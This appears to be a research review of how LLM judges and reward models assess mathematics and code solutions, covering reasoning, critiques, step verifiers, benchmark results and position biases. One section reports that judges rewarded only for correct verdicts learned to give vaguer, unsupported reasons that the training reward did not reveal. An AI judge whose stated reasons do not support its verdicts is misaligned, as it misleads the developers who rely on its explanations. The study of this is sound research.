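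The benefit can be larger when a judge chooses among many solutions. In another of Subramanian's tests, GPT-5.6 rated 16 responses to each of 180 questions that have a single correct answer. Its top-rated response was correct for 74.4% of the questions when it rated without reasoning and 91.2% when it reasoned first. In best-of-N selection like this, the judge picks a wrong solution if it rates even one above all the correct ones.

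However, turning reasoning on lets the judge examine the solution step by step and also makes it better at solving the problem itself. Comparing the judge's accuracy with reasoning on and off therefore measures the combined effect of both changes.

### Do strong judges need to explain themselves?

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that some strong judges can do without a written explanation, though it measured consistency instead of accuracy. Judges compared every pair of answers in both orders, using 650 questions with six answers each, and the study recorded how often the two verdicts on a pair disagreed. In an easy set, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In a hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six.

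The judges normally explained their reasoning before the verdict. When Feng and colleagues told them to give the verdict alone, most became less consistent on both sets. On the hard set, Qwen3-30B's inconsistency rose by 52%, while DeepSeek-V3 held steady or improved. The researchers conclude that weaker judges rely on explanations more than the strongest ones do.

Their own figures weaken this conclusion. When both models wrote explanations, DeepSeek-V3 disagreed with itself on 47% of pairs in the hard set, compared with 41% for Qwen3-30B. On the mathematics questions, the figures were 49% and 34%. DeepSeek-V3 may be the more capable model in general, but it was the less consistent judge, so it may simply have had less consistency to lose.

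Consistency is also an imperfect substitute for accuracy. Across the 13 judges in the study, less consistent judges tended to make more errors on RewardBench 2, with a rank correlation of 0.89. But making a judge more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate, because it can be consistently wrong.

Also, the study removed only the short explanation that DeepSeek-V3 gives when prompted, whereas reasoning models such as GPT-5.6 are trained to work through problems at length. When Feng and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI reasoning model, from low to high, its consistency improved modestly. A strong judge may therefore lose little without a short explanation and still benefit from extended reasoning, as GPT-5.6 did.

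### When the judge already has an answer

If reasoning helps mainly by producing an answer to compare against, supplying that answer should reduce the benefit. Subramanian's main experiments support this. They test decision models, which choose among fixed options and return a probability for each without generating any text. The best of the 14 tested scored 84.6% on JudgeBench, almost the same as GPT-5.6 without reasoning.

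Subramanian then had GPT-5.6, with reasoning on, write one short reference answer for each question, and asked the decision models whether each response's final answer agreed with it. Eleven of the 14 decision models scored between 90.3% and 93.4%, about as well as GPT-5.6 judging the pairs with reasoning. Reasoning was still necessary, but only once per question, and a different model could do it. For the selection task with 16 responses, one reference answer and 16 quick checks by the decision model Jev cost about a sixteenth as much as having GPT-5.6 reason about every response.

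*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found that writing out reasoning can lower a judge's accuracy when the judge has the correct answer. The study tested small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, on solutions to eight sets of questions. Each judge saw the problem, the solution to be judged, the answer key and, where one existed, a full worked reference solution. It gave its verdict either in at most ten tokens or after up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning.

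Thirteen of the judges could give a verdict with or without writing out their reasoning first. On the three mathematics sets, 8 of them were more accurate without it, typically by 2 to 7 percentage points. On general reasoning questions, such as working out whom a pronoun refers to, 8 of the 13 were more accurate when they wrote out their reasoning. Qwen3-4B gained 23 points from doing so on one set of pronoun questions.

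When the judge can see the answer key, judging mathematics mostly means comparing two final answers, and a model that starts recalculating can wrongly reject an answer that matches the key. The scoring may also have favored quick verdicts, because only the final answer determined whether a solution counted as correct, as on JudgeBench, and the quick prompt told judges to look only at that answer.

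Some small judges needed to reason even when they had the answer key. With room to reason, Llama-3.2-1B's score across all eight sets rose from 43% to 66%, while the much larger Phi-4's fell from 89.6% to 87.2%. Writing out more reasoning doesn't always help, but this is consistent with the gains on RewardBench and JudgeBench, where the judge usually has no answer key and must work out which solution is right.

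Judges' transcripts also suggest that independent work matters. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), judges assessed solutions to competitive programming problems and to ARC puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule from worked examples. When the Qwen3.5 judges reached a correct verdict, they had nearly always derived the answer or checked the solution themselves. The errors fit the same pattern, though this doesn't prove that the checking caused the correct verdicts.

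Judges that accepted a wrong solution had usually checked too little, while those that rejected a correct one had often worked at length but made a mistake. On the puzzles, a judge would typically derive a slightly different rule and reject the solution for not following it. On the programming problems, critics assigned to find faults sometimes made errors while tracing the code line by line and reported the result as a bug.

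## What does training a judge to reason add?

Training a judge to reason before giving its verdict makes it more accurate on mathematics than training it to give the verdict alone, and the few tests on code suggest the same. In the most closely matched comparison, which used the same starting models and training data, reasoning added 7 to 11 percentage points on RewardBench's Reasoning section. Other studies report larger gains, but these are partly due to other differences, such as using a stronger model to write the critiques. A judge rewarded only for correct verdicts can also learn to give worse reasons for them.

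### Critiques for a scalar reward model

A scalar reward model can make use of written reasoning even if another model does the writing. Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, had a language model write a short critique of each answer. They added the critique to the end of the answer and trained scalar reward models to score the combined text. Their training data consisted of 5,000 pairs of chatbot answers, each with a person's choice of the better one. For each pair, training reduces this loss:

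−log σ(r(x, y₊, c₊) − r(x, y₋, c₋) − m)

Here x is the prompt, y₊ and y₋ are the preferred and rejected answers, c₊ and c₋ are their critiques, and r is the reward model's score. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's. The margin m is larger when the person found the preferred answer much better.

At test time, the same language model critiqued the new answers, and the reward model read the critiques before scoring. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench's Reasoning section with critiques from a weak model and a strong one. Command R is a version of the Command base model that had already been trained further, including on human preferences.

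| Starting model | No critiques | Critiques by Llama 2 7B | Critiques by GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B base | 54.5% | 43.1% | 75.0% |
| Command 35B base | 71.8% | 73.9% | 85.3% |
| Command R 35B | 90.3% | 74.5% | 87.1% |

GPT-4 Turbo's critiques helped the two base models a lot but slightly lowered Command R's accuracy. *Reward Reasoning Model* reports 86.9% accuracy for the same version of GPT-4 when it judges these pairs itself. The critiques therefore moved all three reward models toward GPT-4's own accuracy, including Command R, which started above it. Llama 2's critiques lowered Command R's accuracy by almost 16 points. A reward model that reads critiques seems to adopt much of the critic's judgment, so its gains depend heavily on how good the critic is.

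Ye and colleagues argue that critiques do more than pass on another model's knowledge. They asked Command R+, one of the models that wrote their critiques, to score each answer from 0 to 10. It gave the correct solution the higher score in only 6.7% of the Reasoning pairs, or 36.9% when it wrote a critique first. A Command 35B reward model that read Command R+'s critiques reached 81.4%. But the 6.7% is a weak baseline. It is far below what guessing would give, probably because Command R+ often gave both solutions the same score and ties counted as wrong.

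The critiques did reduce the need for human labels. A reward model trained on 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques scored higher on RewardBench as a whole than one trained on 200,000 pairs without critiques.

Critique-out-Loud reward models, also from 2024, write their own critiques, so they don't need a stronger critic when judging. According to Zhang and colleagues, the developers train the model on critiques from a much more capable model, then feed the critiques it writes into a separate output layer that produces the score. Zhang and colleagues expect the model to check reasoning poorly because the developers didn't filter the training critiques for correctness.

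### Learning to write critiques by imitation

The generative verifiers of Zhang and colleagues need no separate output layer. The researchers train them by next-token prediction, the same method that teaches a language model to write. Each training example contains a problem x, a solution y, and a text v made up of a critique and the correct "Yes" or "No". Training reduces this loss, summed over the tokens of v:

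−Σ log p(vₜ | x, y, v₁, …, vₜ₋₁)

The training objective adds λ times the same kind of loss on correct solutions, which also trains the verifier to solve problems. This improved its verdicts on every task tested, but setting λ too high made them worse.

The verifier's score for a solution is, as described earlier, the average probability of "Yes" over 32 critiques.

Good training critiques were hard to obtain. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote them, and keeping only those with the correct verdict would still let many poor ones through, because a guess is right half the time. Gemini was therefore also given a correct reference solution while it wrote. The reference was left out of the training examples so that the verifier learned to work without one. The resulting verifiers, built on small Gemma models, outperformed Gemini judging without a reference.

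The headline results are increases in accuracy from 73% to 93.4% on GSM8K and from 28% to 44.6% on MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. The lower figures are the solver's accuracy with a single attempt, so the increases combine the benefit of having many solutions to choose from with the benefit of written critiques. The verifier for MATH had trained only on grade-school problems, so its skill carried over to harder ones, though this doesn't mean it could judge problems it couldn't solve.

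A scalar verifier trained on the same grade-school problems is a better baseline. On the mathematics subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, choosing solutions with the reasoning verifier instead of the scalar one raised accuracy by 0.5 points at elementary level, 1.3 at high-school level, 3.1 at college level and 3.5 in abstract algebra. In abstract algebra, accuracy was 37.9% for the solver alone, 50% with the scalar verifier and 53.5% with the reasoning verifier. The scalar verifier, which writes no critique, provided most of the improvement, but written critiques added more on the harder subjects.

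Zhang and colleagues also trained a generative verifier to answer "Yes" or "No" immediately. It did about as well as the scalar verifier or slightly better, so most of the extra gain came from the critiques, not the change of output layer.

On MATH, the reasoning verifier needed five solutions to match what the scalar verifier achieved with 32, which is 6.4 times fewer. But at 32 critiques per solution, those five require 160 critiques, so using fewer solutions doesn't necessarily save computation. All these tests used mathematics or simple word puzzles, such as sorting a list, so they give no evidence about code.

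### Rewarding correct verdicts

Reinforcement learning can train a judge to reason without example critiques. The pairwise judge in *Reward Reasoning Model* receives a reward of +1 if it chooses the correct response and −1 otherwise, whatever reasoning it writes. The GRPO algorithm then makes the reasoning that led to correct choices more likely.

The researchers also trained a control, DirectJudge, from the same starting models and on the same data, but without written reasoning. On RewardBench's Reasoning section, the 7-billion-parameter control scored 79.5% and the reasoning judge scored 90.0%. At 32 billion parameters, the scores were 90.9% and 98.3%. Reasoning removed about half of the smaller model's errors and four-fifths of the larger one's.

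Reasoning lowered scores on some kinds of question. The smaller reasoning judge scored 80.7% on safety questions, against 85.5% for its control, and the larger one lost four points on a set of deliberately tricky chat questions. Averaged over all sections of RewardBench, reasoning added only 2.0 points for the smaller model and 0.8 for the larger.

The starting models were versions of Qwen that DeepSeek had already trained to reason. The comparison therefore shows how much reasoning helps a trained judge, but not how much the reinforcement learning improved the starting models.

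RewardBench scores also don't reflect a large difference between the reasoning judge and a scalar one. Skywork, a scalar judge with 27 billion parameters, scored 98.1% on the Reasoning section, nearly the same as the larger reasoning judge. But when each judge chose among 32 solutions to each MATH problem, Skywork picked a correct one for 56.3% of the problems and the larger reasoning judge for 89.8%. Even the smaller reasoning judge reached 82.0%, although its training data left out the mathematics pairs built from answer keys. The misleading style cues in RewardBench may explain why Skywork did so well on it. Reasoning is probably not the only cause of the gap on MATH, because the two judges also started from different models.

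Training changed how the larger judge reasoned. The researchers counted keywords in its analyses and those of its starting model. The trained judge used words associated with rechecking in 63% of its analyses, up from 53%, and words associated with breaking down the problem in 8%, down from 17%. They conclude that it spent more effort comparing the two answers and less working on the problem directly. Keywords are a rough guide, since a model can write "wait" without rechecking anything.

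*JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a more detailed reward. Its judge scores each of two answers from 1 to 10. The judge gains 2 points if its scores rank the answers in the same order as the reference scores and loses 1.5 if they don't. It can also gain up to 1 point for scores close to the reference scores, 0.2 for a gap between the two answers at least as wide as the reference gap, and 1 for using the correct format.

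The baseline for JudgeLRM was the same Qwen model after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. On PandaLM, a test of everyday requests with human labels, the fine-tuned model's F1 score was 68.0 and JudgeLRM's was 75.1. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and balances missed cases against false ones. In a published example, the fine-tuned model gives its scores before explaining them, so the two judges differ in when they reason as well as in how they were trained.

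PandaLM contains little mathematics. Its closest category has 35 questions of the kind people type into Wolfram Alpha, a calculation website. JudgeLRM judged 21 of them correctly and the fine-tuned model 17, a difference too small to show which model judges such questions better.

Chen and colleagues also report that JudgeLRM improved most on categories where more of the requests need reasoning to judge. They give a "correlation coefficient" of 0.20, but this is the slope of the line through their data, so a category with 10 percentage points more reasoning-heavy questions tends to show a gain 2 points larger. The correlation is much stronger, at about 0.98, though it rests on only five categories.

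The pattern also depends on the baseline. The correlation is 0.98 for JudgeLRM's gains over the fine-tuned model, but about −0.5 for its gains over the untrained Qwen model, based on the published scores. Fine-tuning had helped least in the categories that supposedly need reasoning, which left JudgeLRM more room to improve there.

The measure of how much reasoning a question needs is doubtful too, because it comes from a language model's ratings. In one published example, the task is to judge two answers, x = 2 and x = 0, to the equation x³ − 4x² + 6x − 24 = 0. The model rated the task as needing little reasoning and labeled x = 2 correct. Substituting 2 gives 8 − 16 + 12 − 24 = −20, not 0. The only real solution is x = 4, so both answers are wrong.

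### Checking every step

The judges described so far learn from a label on the whole solution. A process reward model judges every step, so it needs more detailed training data. PRM800K provides human labels for hundreds of thousands of steps.

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, trained a step-by-step critic called ThinkPRM with about 1% of the step labels in PRM800K. They had QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, write checks of PRM800K solutions. They kept a check only if it matched the human label on every step, followed the required format, and wasn't too long. They then fine-tuned several reasoning models on 1,000 of these checks, which cover about 8,000 steps.

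ThinkPRM's main baseline was a scalar step verifier built on the same starting model and trained on all 712,000 step labels. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution, ThinkPRM led scalar verifiers by up to 8 F1 points. F1 here is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one for locating the first error in incorrect solutions and one for accepting correct solutions, so a verifier that accepts every solution scores zero.

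Much of the benefit of fine-tuning came from fixing basic failures. Before fine-tuning, the reasoning models often solved the problem instead of checking the solution, repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens, or gave a verdict in an unusable format. Changing a few words of the prompt could move the score by 3 to 4 points. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained more than 70 F1 points from 1,000 examples. That gain more likely came from fixing these failures than from a sudden increase in mathematical skill.

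ThinkPRM helped select programs even though its training contained no code. Choosing among programs with ThinkPRM solved nine more of 200 LiveCodeBench problems (4.5 percentage points) than choosing with the scalar step verifier. The scalar verifier was also trained only on mathematics, so the result suggests that written checks transfer to a new subject better than scalar scores do. It doesn't show how either verifier would compare with a judge trained on code.

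Khalifa and colleagues note that marking one step as incorrect can make the critic more likely to mark the following steps as incorrect too.

In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to write longer critiques, then trained it with reinforcement learning. They had noticed that critics often repeat the solver's calculation and then approve it. To produce better examples, they asked the much larger Qwen2.5-72B to critique each step twice, with the second critique either checking the step in a different way or looking for faults in the first. The larger model then merged the two critiques into one.

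The researchers kept a solution only if the second critique gave the right verdict on every step. Among the solutions they kept, the first critique had approved 14% of the incorrect steps and rejected 3% of the correct ones. Those examples show the model how to notice and correct its own mistakes.

The small model was fine-tuned on about 4,500 of these critiques, then trained by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct final judgment and 0 otherwise. The table shows its average F1 over six sets of mathematics solutions.

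| Critic | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained as a critic | 34.1 |
| After fine-tuning on critiques | 54.1 |
| After reinforcement learning with automatic labels | 63.5 |
| After reinforcement learning with human labels | 67.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, untrained as a critic | 63.4 |

To produce the automatic labels, a model completed each solution many times from every step. A step counted as the first error if most attempts from earlier steps reached the right answer but every attempt from that step or any later one failed. Reinforcement learning with these labels achieved almost three-quarters of the gain from human labels.

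The last row suggests that much of the improvement didn't require training as a critic. DeepSeek's reasoning model of the same size was trained to solve problems rather than judge solutions, but it scored within four points of the fully trained critic. When each model's verdict was a majority vote over eight critiques, the gap shrank to 0.6 points (70.5 against 69.9).

The trained critic's feedback also helped a much larger solver. Qwen2.5-72B answered 77.0% of 500 MATH problems correctly at first, and 82.0% after it revised the solutions that the 7-billion-parameter critic had rejected. With feedback from the untrained version of the critic, its accuracy fell slightly, to 76.2%.

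### Does the written reasoning support the verdict?

A critic can reach the expected verdict through a faulty argument, as the main example in *DeepCritic* illustrates. The problem is to find the smallest sum of four consecutive positive even integers that is a perfect square. If the first integer is x, the sum is 4x + 12. The solver sets this equal to y² and then concludes that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4. The paper presents this conclusion as an error, and the trained critic rejects it on the grounds that y only has to be even.

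The claim is true. Since y is even, y = 2k for some integer k, which gives x = k² − 3. The critic overlooked that x must be even, so k must be odd. Then y − 2 = 2(k − 1) and y + 2 = 2(k + 1) are both divisible by 4. The solver's only possible fault is not explaining this. A test that only compares verdicts with labels would still count the critic's judgment as correct.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how often judges' reasons match those of human experts. The experts had compared chatbot answers and explained their preferences, and GPT-5 split each explanation into separate reasons. Each judge listed its own reasons before giving its verdict. Another model then matched the two lists, pairing each of the judge's reasons with at most one of the expert's. A judge's rationale consistency is the share of the experts' reasons that it recovers.

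In one comparison, the task was to write advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the same answer as the expert. The expert gave four reasons, including that the rejected answer was too long and never named the game. o3 gave three of these reasons, while o3-mini gave none. Instead, o3-mini praised the emoji in the winning answer and accepted its heading, "Under 100 Characters", without checking the length.

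Across the whole test, the two models chose the expert's preferred answer about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best models recovered only about 40% of the experts' reasons. The rest of their reasoning may still have been sound, because a judge can have a valid reason that the expert didn't mention. Rationale consistency measures agreement with experts, which is weaker evidence about a mathematical argument than checking the argument itself.

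Wang and colleagues then trained two Qwen3 models with different rewards. One version earned a reward only for the correct verdict. For the other, they multiplied that reward by a score for how well the judge's reasons matched an expert's, so a correct verdict with no matching reasons earned nothing. The score is higher when matching reasons come early in the judge's list. Suppose the expert gave four reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them. The judge's first reason matches, which gives 1/1, and two of its first three match, which gives 2/3. Dividing the sum by the expert's four reasons gives a score of (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If the judge's second and third reasons matched instead, the score would be (1/2 + 2/3)/4, or 0.29.

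| Model and reward | RM-Bench mathematics | RM-Bench code | JudgeBench mathematics | JudgeBench code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, verdict only | 92.6% | 77.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, verdict and reasons | 95.7% | 82.2% | 91.1% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, verdict only | 95.9% | 81.3% | 82.1% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, verdict and reasons | 95.5% | 84.4% | 82.1% | 95.2% |

Rewarding the reasons improved both models on code, but only the smaller one on mathematics. The training data included comparisons of code with expert explanations, which may be why code benefited more consistently. The largest gain was on JudgeBench's code pairs, where the 30-billion-parameter model judged eight more of the 42 pairs correctly. Two equally good judges would differ by that much by chance between 1% and 4% of the time, depending on how much their errors overlap.

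Training with the verdict-only reward made the model's reasons worse. On the test built from the same source as the training data, rationale consistency started at 25%, fell to 21% with the verdict-only reward, and rose to 37% when the reward also counted the reasons. Both versions earned nearly the same reward for their verdicts during training, so their accuracy on the training task did not reveal the decline.

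The researchers had DeepSeek-R1 label faults in the judge's reasons before and after training. Before training, 18% of the reasons praised one answer without comparing it to the other. This rose to 62% after verdict-only training, but fell to almost none after training on both. Vague claims that gave no location, such as "the code has a logical error", also became more common after verdict-only training. Such reasons are less useful to a programmer who has to find the bug, even if the verdict is right.

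The researchers also tried rewarding only the reasons, but the model then gave verdicts that contradicted them, because the reward did not require the two to agree. Giving good reasons and reaching correct verdicts are therefore partly separate skills, and a judge can learn either one without the other.

Khalifa and colleagues found a similar effect when they chose training examples for ThinkPRM. They kept 128,000 written checks when only the verdict on the whole solution had to be right, and 65,000 when every step verdict had to be right. The verifier trained on the smaller set was clearly better at guiding a solver on MATH problems. A check can reach the right overall verdict by luck, but it is much less likely to get every step verdict right that way.

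### When is reasoning worth its cost?

*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to judge both with and without reasoning. In the first stage, the model learned to compare two answers by giving A or B as its first token. In the second, the researchers added the word "tie" to the prompt as a signal to reason, and used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts.

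In combined use, the model always gives a fast verdict first. If the probabilities of A and B are close, and the model also gives noticeable probability to other tokens, a program adds the word "tie" and the model reasons before deciding. The table shows the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter version. The benchmark scores also include subjects other than mathematics and code.

| Mode | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
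|---|---|---|---|
| Fast only | 87.5% | 80.3% | 65.1% |
| Slow only | 91.9% | 88.2% | 72.4% |
| Combined | 92.0% | 87.9% | 73.0% |
| Tokens saved by combining | 39.1% | 22.3% | 6.2% |

Reasoning added between 4 and 8 points of accuracy, but a judgment took 27 seconds on average with reasoning and about 0.12 seconds without it. Combining the two modes kept almost all of the accuracy. It saved the most time on RewardBench, where verdicts without reasoning often had high confidence, and very little on JudgeBench, whose pairs are much harder.

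Across the three benchmarks, the model was confident enough to skip reasoning in 5,687 of 14,632 judgments. It was wrong in only 214 of these, and reasoning would have corrected 64 of those errors. Reasoning about all 5,687 would have taken a great deal of computation and corrected only about 1% of them. Reasoning helped far more on the uncertain cases, where it corrected 1,459 errors.

Reasoning can also replace a correct verdict with a wrong one. Wu and colleagues compared the fast and slow modes on JudgeBench, counting each order of a response pair as a separate judgment. The slow mode corrected a wrong fast verdict in 25.7% of judgments but was wrong where the fast verdict had been right in 18.1%, for a net gain of 7.6 points.

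Always choosing the right mode would give an accuracy of 90.3% on JudgeBench, compared with 73.0% for the combined method. Much of that gain may be out of reach. Both modes were right in 46.4% of judgments, close to the 46.6% expected if their errors were unrelated. Any two judges with these accuracies and unrelated errors would have about the same ceiling, and even two coin tosses would include at least one correct verdict 75% of the time. Approaching 90.3% would require a reliable way to tell which verdict to trust.

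Each training stage made the other more effective. A 4-billion-parameter version trained without the fast stage scored only 55.1% on JudgeBench when it reasoned, often because it never reached a verdict. A version of the same size trained with both stages scored 69.4%.

Large amounts of training data can partly replace reasoning. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model built on a Qwen3 model of the same size, scored 93.7% on RewardBench and 73.4% on JudgeBench, slightly above the slow mode on both. It trailed by almost six points on RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads a judge. Its developers trained it on about 20 million labeled examples, while Wu and colleagues used 20,000. For a developer with few labels, reasoning may be the more practical way to reach this accuracy, but the scalar model uses much less compute per judgment.

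## Is code harder to judge than mathematics?

Neither subject is consistently harder to judge. On RM-Bench, the Qwen3 judges that Wang, Liu and colleagues trained were 11 to 15 percentage points less accurate on code than on mathematics, but on JudgeBench the reasoning models usually did better on code. The two tests use different problems and solvers, so the gaps depend on the pairs of answers being compared as well as the subject. Judging code does require different work from judging mathematics, because a judge that can't run a program has to work out what it would do. On difficult contest problems, models without training in long reasoning have done little better than guess.

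### What a judge has to work out

A mathematical derivation shows its steps. If one line is 3x = 12 and the next is x = 4, a judge can check the second line from the first. A program describes a different calculation for every possible input, and none of those calculations is on the page. This Python function is supposed to report whether a positive whole number n is prime:

```python
def is_prime(n):
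    d = 2
    while d * d <= n:
        if n % d == 0:
            return False
        d += 1
    return True
```

One way to judge a function that tests whether n is prime by trial division is to trace its execution by hand. For n = 9, the function first tries d = 2, which doesn't divide 9, then d = 3, which does, so it returns False. For n = 7, it tries d = 2, which doesn't divide 7, then stops at d = 3 because 3 × 3 is more than 7, and returns True. Both answers are right, and so is the answer for every larger number.

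The function fails only for n = 1. Since 2 × 2 is more than 1, the loop never starts and the function returns True, but 1 is not prime. The fault is a missing check, so a judge that reads line by line won't find it unless it also tries n = 1.

The judge also has to estimate the running time. If n can be as large as 10¹⁸, a prime near that limit needs about a billion passes through the loop, far more than Python can do in the few seconds that contests usually allow. The function would then fail even with the check for 1 added.

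Mathematical arguments can have similar gaps, such as a proof by cases that omits a case. But a single failing input shows that a program is wrong, and a judge can sometimes find one quickly. In an example from *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 reviewed a function for the greatest common divisor. The model traced gcd(35, 21) to gcd(14, 21) and found that the next call had the same two arguments, so the function would never finish. Accepting a program is harder, because no number of successful traces proves that it works on every input.

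### CodeJudgeBench

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeJudgeBench*, built 5,352 response pairs from contest problems on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. Models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the responses, so the mistakes are often subtle. The benchmark has three tasks:

- Writing code (2,103 pairs): the judge chooses between two programs for the same problem. The correct one passes all the unit tests.
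- Repairing code (2,409 pairs): the judge also sees a faulty program and its error message, and chooses between two attempts to fix it.
- Writing unit tests (840 pairs): the judge chooses between two test cases, each with an input and the output that a correct program should produce. The inputs differ, and only one of the outputs is right.

The researchers tested 26 judges. Most received the prompt telling them to write their own answer first. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and its score is the average of the two, so guessing would give 50%. The table shows ten of the judges.

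| Judge | Kind | Writing code | Repairing code | Unit tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% | 82.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Reasoning | 79.2% | 83.3% | 77.3% | 79.9% |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning | 76.9% | 78.2% | 74.1% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning | 74.9% | 75.1% | 67.3% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 71.2% | 71.5% | 54.1% | 65.6% |
| RM-R1-32B | Reasoning, trained as a judge | 65.8% | 63.9% | 58.2% | 62.6% |
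| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ordinary | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.2% | 59.1% |
| Self-Taught-70B | Ordinary, trained as a judge | 57.4% | 59.9% | 51.7% | 56.4% |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | Ordinary, trained as a judge | 59.5% | 59.3% | 49.2% | 56.0% |
| AceCodeRM-32B | Scalar, trained on code | 57.8% | 51.5% | 56.6% | 55.3% |

Qwen3-8B beat both 70-billion-parameter judges by 12 to 14 points on writing and repairing code, although they are almost nine times its size. Its lead was much smaller on unit tests, where it scored only a little above chance. The larger judges are built on an older model, Llama 3.1, so reasoning training may not explain the whole difference.

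Accuracy fell steeply with difficulty. When judging code writing, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98.9% on easy pairs, 90.0% on medium ones and 62.2% on hard ones. Qwen3-8B scored 93.5%, 78.1% and 47.8%. Jiang and colleagues graded each pair's difficulty by how many of the best judges got it right, not by how hard the programming problem was, so low scores on hard pairs partly follow from the definition.

The definition probably doesn't explain all of the decline. Self-Taught-70B was probably not one of the judges used for grading, yet it scored 42.9% on the hard pairs, clearly below chance. This suggests that different judges tend to prefer the same wrong programs.

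Judges' accuracy on code also depended heavily on which model wrote it. Across 12 judges that saw only the code, average accuracy was 79.5% on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62.1% on programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Judges did worse when they rated each program separately on a scale of 1 to 5 than when they compared two programs directly, mainly because about half of the pairs ended in ties. QwQ-32B rated the correct program higher in 46.1% of pairs and the incorrect one higher in 7.3%. Breaking its ties at random would give 69.4% accuracy, still below the 76.9% it achieved with direct comparison.

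### Training to judge and training to solve

Training the reasoning models specifically as judges did not improve their scores on CodeJudgeBench. RM-R1 writes grading criteria for each question before comparing the responses. Both sizes of RM-R1 scored lower than the models they started from, which DeepSeek had trained to reason. The larger RM-R1 scored 62.6%, compared with 67.7% for its starting model.

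Other developers trained the smaller starting model to solve problems instead. The comparison is useful because all four models in the next table have the same origin.

| Model | Further training | Average |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | None | 64.7% |
| RM-R1-14B | Judging responses | 63.1% |
| DeepCoder-14B | Solving programming problems | 66.0% |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | Solving mathematics, then programming problems | 73.9% |

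AceReason gained nine points as a judge without any training in judging. Jiang and colleagues suggest that RM-R1 had too little code in its training data, since training data for judges often concerns general human preferences. RM-R1 also ran with its own prompt, which may account for part of the gap. Training a judge on code may still help. As described earlier, judges with code in their training data became more accurate on code when they were rewarded for good reasons as well as correct verdicts.

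### Judging test cases

Judging unit tests was the hardest of the three tasks for most judges. To check a test case, a judge has to work out the correct output for its input, which means solving the problem and then carrying out the solution by hand. The judge has no program or explanation to examine for mistakes.

*Coding Triangle* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) had models judge individual test cases for AtCoder problems. Some were official cases, which are all correct, and the models had written the others, some of which had wrong outputs. QwQ-32B recognized up to about 90% of the official cases as correct, at every level of difficulty. When judging its own cases, it mostly erred by accepting faulty ones.

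The 90% figure is only a true positive rate, so the results could equally come from a judge that is lenient in general or from one that is especially likely to miss its own mistakes. Either way, a model's own tests are a weak check on its programs. When a model wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs, its programs passed its own tests up to 40 percentage points more often than they passed the official tests.

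### Order and presentation

Reversing the order of two programs changed some judges' accuracy on CodeJudgeBench by up to 14 points. RM-R1-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet favored the second response in all three tasks. Qwen3-32B judged new programs more accurately when the correct response came first, but repairs more accurately when it came second. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate judge, was also the least sensitive to order.

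Removing the comments from programs, which doesn't change what they do, lowered average accuracy only from 70.3% to 69.3%, though RM-R1-14B lost about three points and Claude 4 Sonnet gained more than one. In a later version of the paper, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report that misleading comments and changes to variable names made every judge's verdicts unstable. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon and colleagues (2026) found that superficial features could raise or lower scores in five programming languages, even when judges had to write test cases before scoring.

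*Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) left the CodeJudgeBench programs unchanged and added notes about them to the prompt. One note described the first response as confident and constructive in tone and the second as hesitant. Another described the first as long and detailed and the second as concise. The table shows how these notes affected two small judges on the code-writing task.

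| Judge | Note about the first response | Correct program first | Correct program second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | None | 61.0% | 44.3% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Confident | 92.6% | 8.4% | 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Long and detailed | 30.4% | 72.1% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 67.5% | 75.4% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Confident | 76.4% | 66.9% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Long and detailed | 57.6% | 80.2% | 68.9% |

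The notes barely changed the averages, so they mostly changed which position the judge preferred. With the "confident" note, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose the first response about 92% of the time. It also gave the same verdict in two separate runs on 86% of pairs, up from 59% without a note, but it was no more accurate. The Qwen3-4B scores are less certain because they cover only the roughly 44% of cases where that model gave a usable verdict.

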